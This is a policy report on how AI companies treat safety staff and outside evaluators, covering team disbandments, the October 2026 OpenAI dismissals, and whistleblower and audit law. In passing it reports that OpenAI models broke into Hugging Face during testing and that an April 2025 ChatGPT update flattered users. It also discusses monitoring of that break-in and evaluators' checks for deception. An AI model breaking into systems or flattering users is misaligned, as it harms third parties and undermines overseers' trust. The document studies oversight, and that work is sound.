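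Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its allocation never came near the promised 20 per cent. When Leike resigned that month, he wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether it was behind schedule or had broken the promise.

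Sutskever and Leike announced their departures on the same day. Fortune (2024) noted that three colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner, had already left that year. OpenAI then dissolved the Superalignment team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. John Schulman, a co-founder, took over the work but left that August for Anthropic, which Leike had already joined.

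The team may have lost out on resources for reasons unrelated to its research. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Sam Altman six months earlier, and a team that relies on a senior patron to get chips is vulnerable when that patron falls out with the chief executive. But that would still mean its resources depended on goodwill.

In the summer of 2024, according to the investor news feed CapEdge, Altman repeated the 20 per cent figure, but this time for safety work across the whole company. That promise is much easier to keep, because it includes work OpenAI has to do anyway to sell its chatbot, such as teaching it to refuse requests for bomb instructions.

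### Teams that OpenAI reorganised

OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. Brundage gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, which it had created in 2024 to promote its stated mission. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven employees moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

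OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. Constantin found no dispute that senior staff in existing teams had taken responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk. A spokesperson said the leaders of this work all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job, but Constantin objected that no single team now had an overview of all the risks.

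Managers have a reasonable argument for spreading safety staff across teams. A central team often meets a model when it is nearly finished, and a serious fault is then expensive to fix. A specialist who sits with the engineers can object while the design is still easy to change. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for "harmony of safety and capabilities" when they answered Leike's criticism in May 2024. In *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, Brockman also credited the company with helping to pioneer the assessment of catastrophic risks. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes their remark that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy".

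But the specialist's new manager may have a launch date to meet. A central team can at least disagree as a group, and outsiders notice when it shrinks. Once its members are scattered, outsiders cannot tell whether the company has spread out its safety work or reduced it. They would need to know how many people and how much computing power went to safety before and after each reorganisation, and how many launches changed as a result.

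Kokotajlo gave the closest thing to a public count in August 2024, when he estimated that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI at OpenAI had left. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff trying to publish research about the risks of such AI, and that the communications and lobbying departments had a growing say over what was fit to publish. He was a critic who had already resigned, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. But if his estimate is right, many of the people OpenAI might have spread across the company had left.

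OpenAI replaced some of what it had dismantled. Within weeks of ending its Superalignment team, it created the Safety and Security Committee, which could at first only make recommendations (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). The committee later gained more powers, but the Superalignment researchers gained nothing comparable.

### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

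Gebru and Mitchell co-led Google's ethical AI team. In late 2020 they and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of ever larger language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from text on the web. Google already used such models in its search engine. A manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it.

Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and exactly what they had said, and wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would discuss a leaving date. She also emailed an internal group for women and their supporters, criticising the company's diversity efforts and urging colleagues to stop spending time on them. On 2 December Google replied that it was accepting her resignation immediately because the group email did not meet its expectations of a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired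 her.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, defended the decision about the paper. He said it was submitted for internal review a day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that it left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Some Google researchers replied that internal review had normally checked papers for confidential material, not for how well they covered the literature. An academic conference accepted the paper, and it came out in March 2021.

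More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru. Chief executive Sundar Pichai apologised that her departure had made people doubt their place at the company, and ordered a review. In February 2021 Google announced changes to how it handles sensitive departures, but did not publish the review's findings.

The same day, Google fired Mitchell. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, including by copying confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. News reports said Mitchell had used a program to search her own messages for evidence that Google had mistreated Gebru. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. Both accounts can be true, since she may have broken a security rule to collect evidence against her employer.

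Google needed nobody's consent to remove either woman, so whether Gebru resigned mattered less than it would have at The Wall Street Journal, where the special committee had to consent to the editor's removal but not to a resignation. After the two women left, Google put a senior engineer, Marian Croak, in charge of its responsible AI work and said it would double the number of people studying AI ethics to about 200. Google evidently still wanted research on AI ethics, but the bigger team had no more power over its managers than the old one.

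### Two advisory arrangements at Google

Google announced an outside advisory council on 26 March 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition, and Google would publish a summary of their discussions. The plan gave members no vote on any product and did not oblige Google to follow the council's advice.

One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,500 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google closed the council on 4 April, after nine days and before it had ever met, saying that it couldn't function as the company had wanted.

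The employees had no formal power over the council either, but Google needed them. OpenAI's staff had the same kind of influence when they brought Altman back in 2023. This influence is much better suited to stopping something than to building something, and the petition did not lead to a stronger role for outsiders.

When DeepMind's founders sold their London AI laboratory to Google in 2014, they secured a promise of an ethics board, but Google never named its members. The founders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure closer to a charity's, because they believed no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had rejected the idea and that managers had told staff the talks were over. A review body made up mostly of Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work instead.

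This account rests on unnamed sources, but it is clear from DeepMind's finances that its position was weak. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt. Ben & Jerry's had negotiated its independent board before Unilever bought the company, when the founders could still refuse to sell. DeepMind was asking an owner that already held its shares and funded it to give up control, and it had little to offer in return.

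DeepMind did gain another kind of influence by working inside Google. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its own AI research division and put Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind co-founder, in charge of the combined group. In that role he can probably affect more decisions than an ethics board that rarely meets, but Google can replace him.

### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator. Wang was a programme manager who had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

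OpenAI has given only general reasons for the dismissals. When the Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. On 9 October it said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

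News reports added details that were not in OpenAI's statements. By one account, the company checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. Disappearing messages can hide a leak, but cautious people also use them routinely, and deleted messages can't be used to tell which it was. OpenAI had brought in Redwood after the break-in, so contact with Redwood was not suspicious in itself.

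The three researchers gave different accounts of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak said the head of safety told him in a meeting, with nothing in writing, that the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge. Korbak responded that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. Balesni said OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

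In the letter they published on 8 October, Korbak and colleagues said Wang had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting work, and that the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. They said Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable, in discussion with board members and top executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. They denied being the source of an article in The Information about new model designs that might be harder to monitor, and said the article had damaged their work. They also mentioned a rumour about a leaked board-level memo, and said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

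The two accounts are partly compatible, because someone can follow the habits of a workplace and still break a written rule. The letter mostly argues that the researchers acted in good faith and within the working norms of the time, and says that the company was writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. But the researchers also say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside, and on that the two sides may contradict each other.

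OpenAI had reason to want secrecy, since a stolen model design could be very valuable to a competitor. Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The dismissals also do not look like a simple fight between safety and sales. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety dismissed him. Saachi Jain holds that post, and days earlier she had explained why the company was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

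The letter went to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, and the Mission Advisory Council. Its three requests were that OpenAI keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company, not move forward with designs that make its models' reasoning harder to monitor, and publicly reaffirm that staff may raise concerns, with clear rules on how they may work with outside safety organisations. Reinstatement was not one of the requests.

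The committee has not publicly answered, and it is not publicly known whether anyone told it about the dismissals beforehand or whether it has seen the evidence. Its known powers cover releases and safety practices but give it no express say over who works on them. It could argue that removing METR's main contact affects safety, but only an unpublished contract could show whether this would succeed. The first request has been partly met, because METR and three other groups began work inside OpenAI in November.

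Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November.

Similar disputes had arisen at OpenAI before. In April 2024 it fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information (The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner said he had shared a harmless document with outside researchers for comment, and that managers had earlier reprimanded him for sending the board a memo on poor security. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his departure. In early 2026 it fired a senior safety executive who had opposed plans for erotic content on ChatGPT. OpenAI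 said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

In each case the company accused the person of misconduct, the person believed the company was retaliating, and no independent body has published a finding. If OpenAI's accusations are true, this is bad for OpenAI too, because its remaining staff have no independent confirmation of them. An oversight body that could question everyone involved and publish its findings, like the Journal's special committee, might have cleared OpenAI as easily as embarrassed it.

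### When safety staff did change a release

Staff without formal powers have sometimes delayed or altered products. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model for fear that people would mass-produce fake news with it, and released it in stages until November. The delay cost OpenAI fairly little money because it did not yet sell anything. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives at Google, the company that dismissed Gebru and Mitchell, had later stopped two engineers from releasing a chatbot to the public because it fell short of the company's standards for safety and fairness.

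Google's caution weakened after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The New York Times reported that in March 2023 two Google employees who reviewed AI products recommended against launching the company's chatbot, Bard. Their director, Jen Gennai, changed their report before it went to senior executives. Gennai said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks, and that the reviewers' job did not include saying whether to launch. Google launched Bard anyway, but called it a limited experiment and said it was limited because of the internal debates. The reviewers probably affected how Google launched Bard, but could not stop the launch once a rival had a popular chatbot.

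OpenAI has described one such failure. In April 2025 it updated ChatGPT even though some of its testers felt that the new version's behaviour was slightly off, because other tests and users' ratings looked good. The updated chatbot flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company then admitted that launching had been "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns like the testers' block future launches.

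Something similar may have happened before the Hugging Face break-in. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The letter says OpenAI has since paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. On the day of the letter, OpenAI reported that its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the incident through them. Catching a known attack in a replay is easier than catching a new one, but the result is relevant because the employees had warned about monitoring.

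## What protection could law and outside auditors give to AI safety staff?

Suppose a tester at a San Francisco AI company finds, shortly before a launch, that the new model gives usable instructions for making a poison. The tester sends the results to an outside evaluator the company has invited to study its models. A week later the company dismisses the tester for mishandling confidential information. The tester would struggle to find a law that clearly forbids the dismissal, mainly because American and European whistleblower laws protect reports to managers and public authorities, and an evaluator is neither.

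### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Only the attorney general can seek fines, which go up to $1 million per violation.

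SB 53's strongest staff protections cover employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. The tester almost certainly qualifies. An engineer who noticed the same fault while building the product might not, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the boundary ambiguous. Any employee may report a breach of SB 53, but the law protects only covered employees when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

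A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Risks from information already publicly available in much the same form do not count, so the company might argue that the poison recipe was already on the web. The tester needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger is real.

The harder problem is that the law protects disclosures only to certain recipients. The text on CounselStack lists the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A tester is therefore protected when sending results to a manager, but not when sending the same file to an outside evaluator.

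A careful tester would do both, and then argue that the company dismissed them for reporting to the manager. If the tester shows that this report contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A written ban on sending test results outside might be enough to prove that. A tester who wins can get damages, a court order and legal fees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

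Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to each person who files a report and tell officers and directors about reports at least quarterly, except those a report accuses, as Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains. This gives directors some information that executives did not select, though a quarterly summary may arrive after a product has launched.

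### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The original version protected employees and contractors who raised concerns. In early 2026 the legislature removed that section and cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)). A tester in New York would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports to a supervisor or a public body.

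Illinois's SB 315 bars large developers from retaliating against covered employees who disclose violations of the Act. It also requires an anonymous reporting channel like California's, and staff may call the Illinois attorney general's workplace hotline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But only the attorney general can enforce the Act. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York expressly prohibit private lawsuits under their AI laws, while California lets covered employees sue over retaliation.

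The main new feature of SB 315 is a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028, of whether a large developer is complying with the law's framework requirements. The law sets rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest and on publishing the report. A developer that skips the audit faces the same fines as for other breaches, up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). An auditor could check whether the company had tested for poisons as it had promised in its framework. But the audit would probably come months after the launch and the dismissal, and the auditor could not reinstate anyone.

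The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Under the directive, once workers show that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that the two were unconnected.

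The directive protects staff who report inside the company or to a public authority, but protects going public only in limited circumstances. It works through the employment law of member states, so a tester in Dublin who wrote to the AI Office would have a much better case than one in San Francisco who wrote to an evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, which commits them not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns bans retaliation and confirms that staff may go to government agencies.

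Lawmakers could cover the tester by adding approved evaluators to the list of recipients. They would have to decide who approves evaluators and what evaluators may do with trade secrets, but regulators already answer similar questions for accountants.

### How much evaluators can now see

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants evaluators to work inside the companies.

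In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. On 18 September more than a hundred researchers and organisation leaders signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the companies, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

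Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team this access. Sizov (2026), a Ukrainian report on the terms, says that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risk. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in set categories such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

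METR published an assessment on 5 November after eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, which began before the pledge. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which followed a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that no redaction was important to its conclusions, apart from noted exceptions. METR was able to use its right to describe the redactions in November, but readers still have to trust its judgement on the most important point.

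OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the Goodfire arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and that the programme as a whole falls short of Altman's pledge.

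Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which included the most capable model in the Hugging Face break-in. However, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will get Transluce's complete, unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee.

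The rules on contact with staff would affect the tester most. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

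OpenAI told NPR that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to talk to other employees. Its caution has some basis, since METR disclosed two security incidents this year, including the theft of a key to public models, though METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. But a worried tester at OpenAI would have to assume that management will hear about a conversation with an evaluator before it starts. At Anthropic, a tester could point to the company's encouragement to talk to METR, which would make it hard to defend firing them for doing so.

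Both arrangements still depend on the company's permission. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside the largest banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

### A protected job in European law

European law already protects one kind of employee whose job includes telling their employer that it is breaking the rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires public bodies to appoint a data protection officer, along with companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. The officer checks how the organisation uses personal data, advises it, and deals with the regulator.

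Article 38 of the regulation requires the employer to involve the officer early, provide the necessary resources and access, and give no instructions on how to do the job. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management, and the employer may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. The law lists cooperating with the regulator among the officer's tasks, so an employer cannot treat it as disloyalty. After OpenAI dismissed him, Tomek Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and a similar statute would have settled that question.

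Article 38 bans only dismissals for doing the job, and an employer can give another reason. In a case that the Court of Justice of the EU decided in June 2022, the German company Leistritz had dismissed the head of its legal team, who was also its data protection officer, saying it was outsourcing the work. German law allows a data protection officer to be dismissed only for a cause serious enough to justify ending the job at once, even if the dismissal has nothing to do with data protection. Leistritz argued that EU law did not allow this extra protection. The court held that it did, as long as companies could still remove an officer who was no longer qualified or failed to do the job. Germany's Federal Labour Court then found the dismissal void. Under Article 38 alone, Leistritz might well have won, since a reorganisation isn't a punishment for doing the job.

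In another German case, X-FAB, the data protection officer also chaired the works council, which represents employees. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2023 that an officer may not hold another post that involves deciding why and how the company uses personal data. The Federal Labour Court later accepted the officer's removal because the two roles conflicted. France's highest administrative court held in 2022 that an employer may discipline its officer for breaking internal rules that apply to all staff, if those rules are compatible with the officer's independence.

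If the tester had an officer's protection, the result would depend on which version applied. Under Article 38 alone, the tester would have to show that the dismissal was for sharing the findings, while the company would cite its confidentiality policy. On the French court's reasoning, the tester could answer that a policy against telling an evaluator about a dangerous result is incompatible with the job. Under the German rule, the company would have to prove serious misconduct to a judge, whatever its motive. The German rule would also help an honest employer, because a court would have examined its accusations against the tester.

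The data protection officer's legal protection has limits. The officer can only advise, so a company may disregard what they say. Penalties for interfering with the role have often been small. In 2020, Belgium's regulator fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 for giving the job to its head of compliance, risk and audit, who would have had to check their own decisions. The rule also protects only one named person, while an AI safety tester is more likely to be one of many.

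### Audit, consent and computing power

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposed that AI companies set up internal audit departments, which are standard in large firms. Internal auditors check whether a company's risk controls work, and report to the board instead of to the executives who run the controls. They could discover that nobody had retested the poison fix, and tell the directors before the launch. Schuett also suggested that whistleblowers could contact them. The tester's report would fit SB 53's list more easily if it went to them than to an outsider, particularly if the board gave them authority to investigate.

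The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq does not. Under the EU's code of practice, signatories should assign someone, such as a head of internal audit, to give the board assurance about how the company manages systemic risks. Schuett conceded that internal auditors slow things down, that executives can capture them, and that they are useful only if they can recognise bad practices.

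Executives should not be able to dismiss the head of such a department, or the head of safety, on their own. European banking law forbids a bank to remove its head of risk management without prior approval from the board members who supervise management. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, says that a bank should generally announce the removal and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. An AI company could put the same rule in its charter and give the power of approval to an oversight body such as OpenAI's committee. The newspaper editors' experience suggests that the rule should also make executives go to that body before asking anyone to resign.

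This would not have helped Korbak, who says OpenAI's head of safety dismissed him. To cover ordinary researchers, the company could require the oversight body to review any dismissal of someone who had raised a safety concern in the past year, with the power to see the evidence. The body would not need a veto over each dismissal, and having one would make it a personnel department.

A contract for computing power needs a partner outside the company, because employees cannot easily sue their own managers for chips. At OpenAI, the Foundation could be the partner. The contract could promise, say, 5 per cent of the chips in use each month, rather than a share of what the company has "secured to date", so that the amount grows with the company. It could also require a monthly report to the committee. The safety team could lend back chips it isn't using, since managers will object to reserved chips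 sitting idle. Under the EU code, companies should give the people responsible for systemic risk enough computing power, but the code does not specify how much.

### Secrecy, speed and who pays

Companies have good reason to worry about leaks, but they can protect secrets without letting executives alone decide who may know what. An evaluator can work on company premises and devices, as Transluce will, and a committee can read what the public cannot. These arrangements still keep the evidence from everyone else. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, so talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. If experts cannot yet agree on how to judge the evidence, publishing only an auditor's verdict is less useful than it is in financial auditing.

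Slowness is a bigger problem for yearly audits than for evaluators who work inside the company. A lab may release several models between two Illinois audits. An inside evaluator can work during training, but METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show that answering one question carefully can take longer than a launch schedule allows. In that case, an evaluator with no right to delay the launch depends on the company's willingness to wait.

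There are also too few qualified people. SB 315 gives the field about a year and a half to build up expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. METR's November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and METR is now working at OpenAI as well. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which will help it hire. But METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant in that position would have to stand aside. In a field this small, banning such ties would probably exclude many of the people able to do the work, so disclosure and several competing evaluators may be the best available for now.

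METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but evaluators still depend on the company for access. Transluce hopes to return for a fuller assessment in early 2027, and OpenAI will decide what Transluce can see. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act dealt with a similar problem by having the audit committee, rather than executives, hire the auditor. An AI company's oversight body could likewise choose the evaluators and decide whether they come back.

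A regulator could also pay the outside evaluators. New York will charge large developers to fund its oversight of them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. If a state used such a fee to hire evaluators and gave them a legal right to enter, a company could not pick a lenient evaluator or shut out a strict one. The legislature would still have to explicitly allow staff to talk to the evaluators.
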